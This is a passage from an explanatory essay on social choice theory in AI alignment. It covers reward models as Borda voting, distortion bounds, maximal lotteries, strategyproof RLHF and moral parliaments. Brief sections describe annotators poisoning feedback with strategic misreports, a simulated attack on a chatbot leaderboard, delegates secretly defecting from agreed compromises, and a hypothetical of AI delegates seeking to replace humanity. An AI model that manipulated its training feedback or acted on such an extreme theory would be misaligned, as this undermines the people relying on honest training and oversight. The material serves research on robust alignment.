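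The annotator prefers X to Z and Z to Y. Suppose the developer limits the model's two weights so that their squares sum to 1. Training then puts a weight of about 1 on detail and 0.06 on caution, and the model ranks Y above Z. This happens because X is much more detailed than Y or Z, and a heavy weight on detail lets the model predict X's two comparisons with confidence. Y and Z differ by only 0.1 on each feature, so getting their order right would barely reduce the loss.

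With several annotators, the same thing can happen without an explicit limit on the weights. Training penalizes a wide score gap between two answers if some annotators prefer the lower-scoring one, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Training then uses the limited weights to separate the answers in as many comparisons as possible, or the answers that differ most, and the scores may fail to reflect a small difference on which everyone agrees.

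Unanimity can fail even with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree or come from a simple neural network of any fixed width. For polynomials of degree two, their construction needs only three annotators and eight answers. It needs more answers as the model grows, though, and a model flexible enough to give each answer in a particular pool its own score will respect unanimity there. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every pool, but it does not show that large reward models often make this mistake.

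One remedy is to replace the loss with an adapted voting rule, as Ge and colleagues did. Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the loss and change the data. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a model with adjustable weights on fixed features respects unanimity if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. No natural dataset has this property, but developers can choose which answers to compare and how heavily to count each comparison. Even with such data, the model may contradict majority preferences when those preferences contain no cycle.

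The failure may matter little with large groups of annotators, because they seldom agree unanimously on anything. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more in Constitutional AI, where a few written principles are used as the voters. An answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another could then receive the higher reward.

### Losing the strength of preferences

Comparisons, like rankings, leave out how strongly people feel. Gölz and colleagues study how much this can reduce *welfare*, which they measure as average utility. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses answer x over answer y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η measures how closely choices follow utilities. At η = 5, a user whose utility is 0.2 higher for x than for y chooses x 73% of the time.

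For example, suppose about 20% of users have a utility of 1 for X and 0 for Y, while the other 80% have a utility of 0 for X and 0.1 for Y. At η = 5, the first group almost always chooses X, and the second chooses Y 62% of the time. X and Y each win half of their comparisons, as they would if every user were indifferent. But X produces average welfare of 0.20 and Y only 0.08. If X is hidden among many answers like Y, a developer with one comparison per user cannot tell which one it is. A random guess will almost always pick an answer like Y, which produces about 40% as much welfare as X.

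*Distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the welfare a rule delivers from limited information. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This expression compares the effects of weak and strong preferences on the vote. The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest where two answers are nearly equal and flattens as the gap grows. At η = 5, a very weak preference shifts about 2.5 times as many choices per unit of utility as the strongest possible one. A large, mildly interested group can therefore cancel out a small group with much more at stake.

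Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, Bradley–Terry training puts all the probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above.

| η | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The square appears because the Borda count compares two answers by how each does against the rest of the pool, so the curve can distort the comparison twice. For large η, the Borda winner's worst case is at least about η, which is twice the minimum. Nash learning from human feedback, which is based on lotteries, achieves the minimum.

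The drift penalty can make the outcome much worse. Suppose annotators mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, that the starting model almost never gives. Most people like c best, get a small benefit from a and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority loves b. The reward model fits the many comparisons with c and can score b above a. Since the penalty keeps the policy away from c, the policy then gives b instead of a. Gölz and colleagues show that the welfare loss in such cases can grow exponentially with η. The loss has no limit if the developer can choose particular pairs to compare, instead of drawing the two answers independently.

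Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives, and is not inherent in RLHF. They analyze a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to η × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the mismatch. If some response appears 100 times as often in the compared answers as in the starting model's answers, B is at least 4.6. With no mismatch, RLHF matches the best possible rule up to a constant factor.

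This reply largely answers the most alarming result. Developers can act on it by collecting comparisons of answers sampled from the model they are about to train, instead of reusing data from another model. The lower limit still holds, because no choice of answers to compare can recover the strengths of preference that single comparisons leave out.

The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The leaderboard fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices, so in the worst case the top model could be far less useful to the average user than one ranked below it. Gölz and colleagues also worry that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, because the ranking is sensitive to which models are compared with each other.

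### What a second comparison reveals

Developers could recover some of the lost information by asking each annotator for more than one comparison. With only one comparison each, a group that is indifferent between the answers can't be distinguished from one in which half love X and half hate it. Suppose each annotator compares X with Y and then with Z, an answer similar to Y. If everyone is indifferent, the two results are unrelated, and X wins both or loses both only half the time. If half the annotators love X and half hate it, X wins both or loses both about 99% of the time at η = 5.

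Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator can reveal the full mix of preferences in the population, under mild conditions on how preferences relate to features of the answers. A developer could then maximize average welfare or choose an objective that favors more equal outcomes. For instance, an answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half, but some developers would prefer the first.

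In the earlier example, where 20% of users love X, two comparisons from the same person agree about 62% of the time, which shows that some people feel strongly. But they would agree equally often if 20% of users hated X and everyone else mildly preferred it, in which case X would be the worst choice. Without further assumptions, the developer would need a third comparison from each person to tell the two cases apart.

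Extra comparisons also help only if the rule uses them. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons each user makes, their lower limit still applies to any rule that avoids answers that lose every head-to-head vote. The Borda count and most other respected voting rules avoid such answers. To do better, a developer must sometimes let a minority with strong preferences defeat a majority with weak ones, which many people would consider undemocratic. Developers can also learn how strong people's preferences are by asking them to pick the best of three answers or by recording how long they take to decide.

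### From ideal conditions to real training

The proof that reward models rank answers by Borda score requires every answer to be compared with the same mix of alternatives. Real datasets often compare some answers more than others, and each answer may appear only once. The reward model then has to infer the missing comparisons from similar answers, using features that may not capture what annotators cared about. The result therefore shows what standard training tends to favor, but it can't predict the exact ranking a particular model will learn.

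Measured distortion is also much smaller than the worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person for training and calculated welfare from ratings they had held back. They tested Nash learning, not a Bradley–Terry reward model. For each of six overlapping groups, they divided the highest welfare that any single lottery over the coffees could give the group by the welfare the group received. This ratio averaged 1.28 for the worst-served group. A version that could serve groups differently reduced it to 1.08.

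Serving the coffees at random gave a ratio of 1.12. Training on everyone's comparisons raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than they were with no training. In a second test, a language model playing 16 personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The ratio was 1.36 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.07 for the group version.

In both tests, the simulated choices followed the ratings exactly, and under that condition the theoretical worst case has no upper limit. Real preferences seem to cause far fewer problems than the ones theorists construct. But Brodkey and colleagues also kept every lottery, including the ideal ones, fairly close to an even mix of the options. This restricts how much any method can gain or lose, so the ratios could be larger for a chatbot whose training moves it further from its starting point.

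## Choosing by lottery and resisting strategic votes

When majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, whichever option a rule picks as the single winner, some majority prefers another. A *maximal lottery* instead assigns each option a probability of being chosen, so that no other option or lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe it as the solution to a game.

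Two players each name an option, possibly at random. The first player scores the majority margin, which is the share of voters who prefer the first player's option minus the share who prefer the second player's, and the second player loses the same amount. Because the game treats the players alike, each has a strategy that never loses on average, whatever the other does, and that strategy is a maximal lottery.

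Suppose 100 annotators rank three answers as follows.

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 40 | B, C, A |
| 30 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 60 to 40, a margin of 0.2. B beats C and C beats A by 70 to 30, a margin of 0.4 each. If the lottery gives the answers probabilities a, b and c, it breaks even against every opponent when

- 0.4c = 0.2b (against A)
- 0.2a = 0.4c (against B)
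- 0.4b = 0.4a (against C)

The lottery is therefore 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. C gets the smallest share because the contest between A and B is the closest, which would be hard to explain to C's voters.

When a Condorcet winner exists, a maximal lottery gives it all the probability, so the lottery doesn't share power in proportion to support. *Random dictatorship*, the earlier rule of adopting a randomly drawn annotator's favorite, gives each option a probability in proportion to its first-place rankings.

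| Rule | 55/45 profile | 30/40/30 profile |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B | B |
| Maximal lottery | A | 40% A, 40% B, 20% C |
| Random dictatorship | 55% A, 45% B | 30% A, 40% B, 30% C |

In a maximal lottery, exact copies of an answer share its probability and change nothing else, but near-copies can have other effects. If 51% of annotators prefer a reworded A to the original, and the two do equally well against B and C, the reworded version gets all of A's 40% probability and the original gets none. Users would hardly notice this change because both versions give the same advice.

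### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to policies. The developer trains a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one answer to another, and doesn't convert the predictions into a score for each answer. Training then looks for the policy π with the best worst-case result against any rival π′:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(an answer from π is preferred to one from π′)

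With a short list of answers and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the solution is the maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that this still holds if indifferent annotators choose at random. For example, if 50% prefer A, 30% prefer B and 20% don't care, random choices make the result 60% to 40%, but A still leads by 20 percentage points.

Developers can calculate the lottery exactly for three answers but not for everything a language model might write, so they approximate it by *self-play*, in which the model learns to produce answers that people would prefer to those of its own earlier versions. If the model trained only against its latest version, it could cycle through answers without settling on any mix. In the 30/40/30 profile, the best reply to B is A, the best reply to A is C, and the best reply to C is B. If each new version instead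 plays against the mix of all earlier ones, the share of versions that choose each answer approaches 40%, 40% and 20%. The algorithm that Brodkey and colleagues tested on coffee ratings also averages the policies from every round of training to produce its final policy.

Gölz and colleagues prove in a few steps that Nash learning achieves the lowest worst-case distortion possible with one comparison per user.

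1. On the Bradley–Terry curve with η = 5, a utility advantage of d raises an answer's chance of winning above 50% by at most 1.25d and at least 0.493d.
2. It follows that, for any answers x and y, P(x beats y) − 0.5 is at most 1.25 × utility of x − 0.493 × utility of y. This also holds for averages over users and over lotteries.
3. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed rival, including the policy with the highest welfare. So 1.25 × welfare of the Nash policy − 0.493 × highest welfare cannot be negative.
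4. The highest welfare is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53, times the welfare of the Nash policy.

This matches the lower limit that applies to every rule. The guarantee also holds regardless of which pairs people compare or how tightly the developer limits drift, as long as "highest welfare" means the highest among policies within that limit. But 40% of the achievable welfare is a weak guarantee.

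### Rules that no one can gain by cheating

Maximal lotteries are open to strategic voting. In the 30/40/30 profile, suppose one of the annotators who rank A, B, C falsely reports B, A, C. The margin of A over B falls from 0.2 to 0.18, and the lottery becomes 40.8% A, 40.8% B and 18.4% C. By ranking their favorite second, the annotator has made both A and B more likely at the expense of C, their least preferred answer. If five annotators with that ranking do this, C's probability falls to 11%.

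Random dictatorship picks the top choice on one randomly drawn ballot. This removes the incentive to vote strategically, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and an honest ballot then gets the voter their favorite option. Gibbard proved in 1977 that when people may have any preferences over three or more options, no other lottery rule is both strategy-proof and certain to pick an option whenever everyone ranks it first.

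Other rules can resist strategic voting if preferences have more structure. In *voting issue by issue*, people vote separately on each question the system will face. Each question has two possible answers, and extra votes for an answer never make it less likely. A false vote can then only hurt the voter on that question and doesn't affect the others. This argument fails if people care about combinations of answers. Someone who wants a chatbot to either answer two related requests or refuse both may have reason to vote against their own view on one of them.

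### Restating alignment as effects on people

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues, develops this approach for AI systems. It describes each person by the weights they place on features of an outcome, and each decision by how two options differ on those features. A system's *impact* is the average of

difference between the options × (probability of choosing the first − 0.5)

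over the decisions it will face. A person's welfare is the sum of the impact on each feature multiplied by that person's weight. Zero welfare means that the person does no better than if the system flipped a coin.

For example, suppose a chatbot faces two decisions equally often. In one, the first answer has 2 more units of detail and 1 fewer unit of caution than the second, and the chatbot picks it 80% of the time. In the other, the first answer has 1 more unit of caution, and the chatbot picks it 90% of the time. The average impact is 0.3 for detail and 0.05 for caution. Someone who weights detail at 1 and caution at 2 has a welfare of 0.4.

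Welfare is a complicated function of a model's weights but a linear function of its impact. A designer can therefore use standard methods to find the best achievable impact, add conditions such as a minimum welfare for each person, and work back to a model. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this to prove that voting issue by issue is strategy-proof. They also show that a single model can reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as the designer wants. The model's randomness replaces the lottery, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person.

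Ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons has the same average effect as drawing a random annotator for each question and copying that person's choice, provided the training questions match the ones the system will face. When annotators always choose the answer they like better, this is a form of voting issue by issue, and nobody gains by lying. Annotators whose choices are noisy, however, can gain by exaggerating. For example, an annotator who would honestly pick X over Y 73% of the time does better by picking it 88% of the time, and better still by always picking it.

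This differs from the earlier example, in which 36 annotators manipulated the Borda count, because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the system chooses between two answers with the probabilities it learned from annotators. Policy training usually pushes the system further toward the highest-scoring answer. Once only the top answer matters, annotators again have a reason to rank their favorite's closest rival lower than they think it deserves.

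### The cost of preventing manipulation

Strategy-proof rules ignore how strongly people feel, because anyone could exaggerate. If nine people would each gain 1 from answer X and a tenth person would lose 100, random dictatorship still picks X 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of random dictatorship has no upper limit.

They then measured the loss on real choices in four areas. They estimated each person's weights and compared a random dictatorship with the policy that maximizes total welfare. The "majority margin" here is the average gap between the two sides, so a margin of 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83% to 17%.

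| Data | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. If majorities were equally large on important and unimportant questions, the losses would range from 34% to 59%. The losses found were lower, which implies that people tended to agree more when more was at stake. When individual choices were highly consistent, random dictatorship also produced the smallest differences in welfare between people.

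The trolley figure is the least reliable because the estimated weights predicted only 60% of people's held-out choices, compared with 88% for kidneys. Some of the apparent disagreement about trolleys is therefore probably noise. The food data came from only 19 people. The participants also had little reason to lie, so these results show what is lost by protecting against manipulation, but not how much manipulation that protection prevents.

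Some of the 2,387 annotators of chatbot responses did worse under random dictatorship, RLHF and the policy that maximizes total welfare than they would have with a coin flip. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevents this but lowers average welfare. Such a rule also relies on people's reports of their own losses, so it no longer protects against exaggeration.

### What one dishonest annotator can do

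*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single annotator who strategically misreports their preferences during training can make one existing method produce almost arbitrarily bad results. In the paper's example, an annotator who disagrees with everybody else moves the policy away from what the others want by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to no one.

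They also prove that, with k annotators, any strategy-proof method can do k times worse than the best policy. With ten annotators, such a method can end up with only 10% of the achievable welfare. This is again a worst case, and Wojtowicz and colleagues measured far smaller losses, although the two groups measure welfare differently.

They partly remedy this by taking the median of the annotators' weights for each feature. If five annotators weight caution at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If the last one reports 50 instead, the mean jumps to 12 and the median stays at 3. The method also accounts for uncertainty by choosing the policy that does best under the least favorable weights consistent with the data. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that annotators then have little to gain by lying, provided they make enough comparisons and the policy can adjust each feature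 independently. The second condition fails if more detailed answers are always less cautious. A median can also ignore a large minority. If three annotators weight caution at 0 and two at 10, the median is 0.

Another approach is to search for profitable lies during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes how designers of automated auctions do this. A program looks for the false bid that would help a bidder most, and training penalizes the gain. The search may miss the most profitable lie, so a system can seem to resist lying in training but fail against a bidder who searches harder.

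People can also manipulate a result without misreporting their preferences. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a public chatbot leaderboard. The attacker finds the language in which a favored model ranks highest and adds up to 10,000 votes in that language, about 10% of the dataset. The added votes are copies of real ones, so each reflects an honest preference. A strategy-proof rule doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee holds only if the participants don't choose the questions.

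### Should a lottery decide a safety question?

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Answer A names them, B gives a general warning, and C refuses and suggests calling a poison hotline. If annotators split as in the 30/40/30 profile, the maximal lottery selects A 40% of the time.

That figure applies to someone who asks once. The chance of getting answer A rises to 78% for someone who asks three times and 92% for someone who asks five times. The lottery therefore almost always answers a persistent user with bad intentions, while a worried parent who asks once will probably not get the details. The developer could keep the same draw whenever a user repeats a question, but people can get a new draw by rewording the question or opening another account.

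Lotteries are also a poor way to settle facts. In List and Goodin's example of 51 voters, a majority is right about 93% of the time, but a random dictatorship, which adopts the answer of one voter picked at random, would be right only 60% of the time. In Brodkey and colleagues' test with explanations of why the sky is blue, an even lottery gave a third of its probability to two false answers. The worst-served group could have had 1.74 times as much welfare as it got from the lottery.

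A developer could rule out unsafe answers first and hold a lottery among the rest. But if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, removing one answer leaves two, and the stronger of them wins with certainty. B wins if A is removed, C wins if B is removed, and A wins if C is removed, so whoever decides which answer is unsafe also decides the winner.

The case for a lottery is stronger when every option is tolerable and similar questions come up often, because each side then gets its way some of the time. One example is how hard a chatbot should press its users about eating beef. Chatbots already sample their answers at random, so a deliberate lottery would often replace odds that nobody has examined with ones that somebody has justified.

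### Serving different policies to different people

If people want different things, a developer can also keep several policies and match them to users. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, half the users get a utility of 1 from the first answer and 0 from the second, and the other half get the reverse. Every lottery between the two answers produces average welfare of 0.5, but giving each group its favorite produces 1.

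The gain depends on how much group membership reveals about preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it reveals nothing, no method can improve on Nash learning's worst case. If almost everyone in a group shares a favorite, and the drift limit allows the policy to provide it, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning that almost no welfare is lost. Because users can belong to several groups, six groups can produce up to 64 combinations. That is too many to train separately, so the algorithm keeps one lottery per group and blends the lotteries of the groups each user belongs to.

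Halpern and colleagues describe a method that trains a few reward models and weights them so that together they reproduce the annotators' split on each pair of answers. It doesn't require sorting people into groups first. For the 55/45 profile, a model with a weight of 55% would rank the answers A, B, C, and another with a weight of 45% would rank them B, C, A. The developer could show users both models' top-ranked answers, write a compromise, let each user pick a model, or draw a model at random according to the weights, which gives the same odds as random dictatorship.

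Matching policies to users works best when an answer mainly affects the person who receives it. It would suit many disagreements about length or tone, although Halpern and colleagues note that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. It doesn't suit the question about poisonous gas. The 40 annotators who rank the full answer last may worry about what other people would do with it, and giving these annotators a separate policy wouldn't address that worry. The people most likely to misuse the information would also be the first to choose the policy that provides it.

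## Voting among moral theories within one system

A single decision-maker may be unsure what is right, a problem philosophers call *moral uncertainty*. Giving different people different policies doesn't help with this. Most proposed solutions start from the decision-maker's *credence* in each moral theory, meaning how likely they think it is to be correct.

Suppose a woman with dementia asks her companion chatbot when her husband, who died years ago, will be home. The chatbot can tell a comforting lie (A), ask about her memories of him (B) or tell her the truth (C). Its designers have 50% credence in a theory in which only welfare matters, 30% in a theory of duties in which lying is wrong and evasion is a lesser wrong, and 20% in a theory of virtue in which tact is highly valued. Each theory has its own scale for scoring the answers.

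| Theory | Credence | A: lie | B: ask about memories | C: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 50% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Duty | 30% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Virtue | 20% | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The simplest method, *my favorite theory*, follows the theory with the highest credence, so the chatbot lies. Another method, *maximizing expected moral value*, treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, it multiplies each theory's score by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. A gets 5, B gets 7.8 and C gets 4, so the chatbot asks about her memories.

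### Comparing stakes across theories

The second calculation assumes that a point of duty is worth the same as a point of welfare, but nothing in either theory supports this. If duty points count ten times as much, C wins with 31 to B's 24. If welfare points count four times as much, A wins with 20 to 19.8. Expected moral value can therefore support any of the three answers, depending on how duty points are weighted against welfare points.

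Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, note that no method for making such comparisons is widely accepted, and that philosophers dispute whether they are possible. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) goes further and argues that expected moral value is undefined under minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. But it also concludes that every rule for deciding under moral uncertainty has pathological results, so abandoning expected value does not remove the problem.

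Voting avoids the exchange rate by tying each theory's influence to its credence, regardless of how large its numbers are. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, the philosopher defends the Borda count for theories that only rank options. Weighting each theory's ranking by its credence gives B 120 points, A 100 and C 80.

*Variance voting* also uses the size of the differences between options, after rescaling the scores so that every theory's scores have the same spread. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss this method for theories that measure differences between options but share no common scale. Variance voting also picks B.

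### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that resolving disagreement among moral theories might involve bargaining as well as voting. His 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, describes an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the decision-maker does what the parliament decides.

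Bargaining lets a minority give way on issues it cares little about in return for support on those it cares about most. In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness. This person might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on threats to human survival.

If the option with the most votes always won, a majority would have no reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord therefore favor *proportional-chances voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This resembles random dictatorship, except that delegates can first trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises.

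If the chatbot's delegates make no deal, each votes for their theory's favorite option, and the result is a lottery with a 50% chance of A, 20% of B and 30% of C. This lottery has an expected value of 6.6 on the welfare scale, 4.2 on the duty scale and 3.5 on the virtue scale. Choosing B for certain scores 8, 6 and 10, so every delegate has a reason to accept it.

In both Bostrom's post and Newberry and Ord's paper, the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but the parliament adopts the option with the most votes. This keeps the incentive to compromise without the risk that an option with very little support wins.

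A parliament of this kind is still an imprecise procedure. Newberry and Ord apply it to a diner who has doubts about the ethics of eating animals and must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. They judge what the delegates would probably do, rather than calculating it, and conclude that the curry is the most plausible result.

### Bargaining by formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined negotiation with a standard formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. It picks the option or lottery x that maximizes

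(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ

where uᵢ(x) is theory i's score for x, pᵢ is the credence in that theory, and dᵢ is the score that it would get if negotiations failed. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten multiplies every product by the same amount, so the exchange rate has no effect.

Suppose failure would give each theory its lowest score, which is 0 in the chatbot case. A and C then have a product of zero, because each is the worst option for at least one theory. B has a product of about 7.7, and no lottery has a higher one. If the welfare theory gave B 1 point instead of 8, the Borda count would still pick B, but the formula would pick a lottery of about 46% A, 39% B and 15% C.

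| Method | Result in the original case |
|---|---|
| My favorite theory | A |
| Expected moral value, scores as given | B |
| Expected moral value, duty points × 10 | C |
| Borda count or variance voting | B |
| Proportional chances, no deal | 50% A, 20% B, 30% C |
| Proportional chances, deal reached | B |
| Nash bargaining solution | B |

The formula has its own arbitrary input, the outcome if the moral theories fail to agree, which no fact determines. It also rates some gambles as highly as compromises. For a donor torn between a poverty charity and an animal charity, it can recommend splitting the money in proportion to the donor's credence in each theory, but it rates a weighted coin flip for the whole sum just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the formula, since people who want to split their donations would rarely be just as happy to flip a coin.

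Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, take the appeal of proportional splitting more seriously, noting that philanthropists already split billions of dollars roughly this way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected moral value, but in the 2024 journal version of their paper they considered the question open.

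### Counting theories, options and decisions

The result of "my favorite theory" depends on what counts as a single theory. If the designers divide the welfare theory into two versions with 25% credence each, the duty theory becomes the favorite and the chatbot tells the truth, even though nobody has changed their mind. The other methods avoid this problem because two versions that agree about the options have the same combined weight as the original.

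Adding options can still change the winner of a Borda count when the voters are theories. If the chatbot also considers two clumsier ways of telling the truth, which every theory ranks just below C, C wins with 280 points to B's 260. MacAskill proposes weighting each option by a measure of how much of the range of possible actions it covers. In *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, Tarsney (2019) doubts that any natural measure of this kind exists and instead proposes a rule based on head-to-head comparisons.

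Removing options that every theory considers worse than some alternative would fix this example. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest a similar repair for both bargaining and expected value with rescaled scores. But removing those options doesn't address extra options that at least one theory considers slightly better than the original.

The result can also depend on whether the decision-maker considers choices separately or together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to local homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She has 50% credence in a utilitarian theory that gives most weight to where the money goes and 50% in a common-sense theory that gives most weight to not killing. If she applies the formula to each choice separately, she flips a coin for each one, and the average score is 0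 under each theory. If she applies it to both choices together, she lets two people die and gives the money to preventing extinction, which scores 9 under each theory.

This is a serious objection because nobody can plan a lifetime of choices at once. Several other methods have a similar problem. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson shows that my favorite theory, the Borda count and variance normalization can all recommend a series of choices that every theory expects to be worse than the opposite choices. Newberry and Ord accept that a parliament is vulnerable too. They recommend convening it for decisions with significant moral stakes and well-defined options, which makes the method usable but does not solve the problem.

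### Fanatical theories

Expected moral value can give great influence to theories that almost nobody believes. Suppose the chatbot's designers have 0.1% credence in a theory that gives the truth 10,000 points and the other answers none. This adds 10 points to C, enough for it to win. In a parliament, that theory would have one delegate in a thousand, no matter how many points it gave the truth.

This limit appeals to people who worry about an AI system acting on a single extreme theory. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes a simulated moral parliament to help steer AI agents. For instance, if utilitarian delegates wanted to replace humanity, Kantian delegates would adamantly oppose it. The paper acknowledges that a parliament would not guarantee a good result.

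Bargaining can also lead to fanaticism, because a theory with a lot to lose from failed negotiations is in a weak position. Suppose one theory has 99% credence and another has 1%, and failure would be no worse for the second than the first theory's preferred option. The conditions that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive then imply that bargaining selects the 1% theory's preferred option if the 99% theory would lose more than 100 times as much from failure as from that option.

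It is also unclear how much protection from fanaticism is desirable. Someone who is almost certain that only consequences matter might still reasonably refuse to kill one person to save slightly more people, because killing would be so wrong if they were mistaken. Newberry and Ord cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty must be reckless about tiny probabilities, too timid about them, or inconsistent across different sets of options. The parliament is inconsistent in this way when the theories' rankings form a Condorcet cycle.

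### Would the delegates keep their deal?

Even when a compromise is better for every theory, delegates may have a reason to break it. If everyone has agreed on B, the welfare delegates can secretly vote for A, which makes the result an even lottery between A and B and raises their expected score from 8 to 9. The duty delegates can raise theirs from 6 to 7.2 by voting for C. If both groups do this, A gets the most votes and the chatbot lies, just as it would under "my favorite theory".

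A designer can prevent this by making agreements binding, since the delegates are imaginary. The false lottery is harder to maintain if language models play the delegates, because their training data may describe the trick. Delegates who know that the option with the most votes will win have no reason to make concessions to a small minority.

Experiments with simpler agents show how compromise can fail. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. In one method, a separate learner represented each moral theory and learned to use a limited supply of votes to bring about the outcomes that theory favored.

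In one test based on the trolley problem, the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley toward two people, or push a large man in front of it. A utilitarian theory ranked pushing highest, and a theory of duties ranked doing nothing highest. Diverting the trolley was the obvious compromise, but the agent essentially never chose it, because the theory with more credence voted for its own top choice and won. Compromises sometimes appeared when the learners were trained without being told which theory they would face.

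Variance voting did better in this test because it calculates each theory's vote from its actual scores, which leaves no room for tactical voting. The agent often diverted the trolley when credences were close. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever choose to a simpler version of the problem, the agent let the trolley continue in many cases where it had previously intervened. The new action stretched the range of the utilitarian scores, so rescaling shrank the differences between the other options. Vote budgets did not have this problem.

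Language models may instead agree too easily. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports 120 simulated policy discussions in which models acted as delegates for different values. When the same model played every delegate, the delegates tended to pick the same option whatever values they represented. In a child-welfare scenario, using a different model for each delegate reduced the concentration of first choices from 70.9% to 46.1%. Agreement among delegates played by one model is therefore weak evidence that they reached a compromise.

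### Tests with language models

Researchers have built few such systems, and most tests leave out the bargaining. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combined models trained on different moral theories by maximizing expected moral value. The combined system matched common-sense judgments better than a single model and did about as well as Delphi, an earlier system for moral judgments. However, the part of the evaluation involving PhD students used at most 16 sentence pairs, and the paper did not test moral dilemmas.

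*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes a fuller parliament, in which delegates for three moral theories would each write an answer, revise one another's answers and score the results. The researchers tested only the scoring. They gave three chatbots 40 examples with scores chosen by people, then asked them to score 20 more answers according to each theory. Total squared error was 35% to 72% lower than when the same chatbots gave one overall score per answer. The comparison gave the parliament an advantage, because the baseline chatbots saw no examples and had to match three different scores with a single number.

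The choice of panel members can affect the outcome as much as the voting method. In *Simulating Ethics* (2025), six simulated ethicists and stakeholders debated a medical dilemma and voted. In a second debate, a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist, and the other four participants all reached different final positions than they had in the first. Some of this change could be chance, since there were only two debates, but it suggests that designers can influence the outcome by choosing the delegates as well as by setting the credences.

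A more recent project, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, tested whether a parliament's conclusions affect what models do. One of its parliament's six delegates represented norms that distant civilizations might share. The researchers varied that delegate's voting weight from 0% to 90%, used the parliament to write constitutions, and gave these to models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 30 ethical scenarios. According to early results in *What can we say about the cosmic host*, each family of models had its own tendencies, and the constitutions did not easily shift any family's focus on human interests.

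## Finding statements that a divided group can accept

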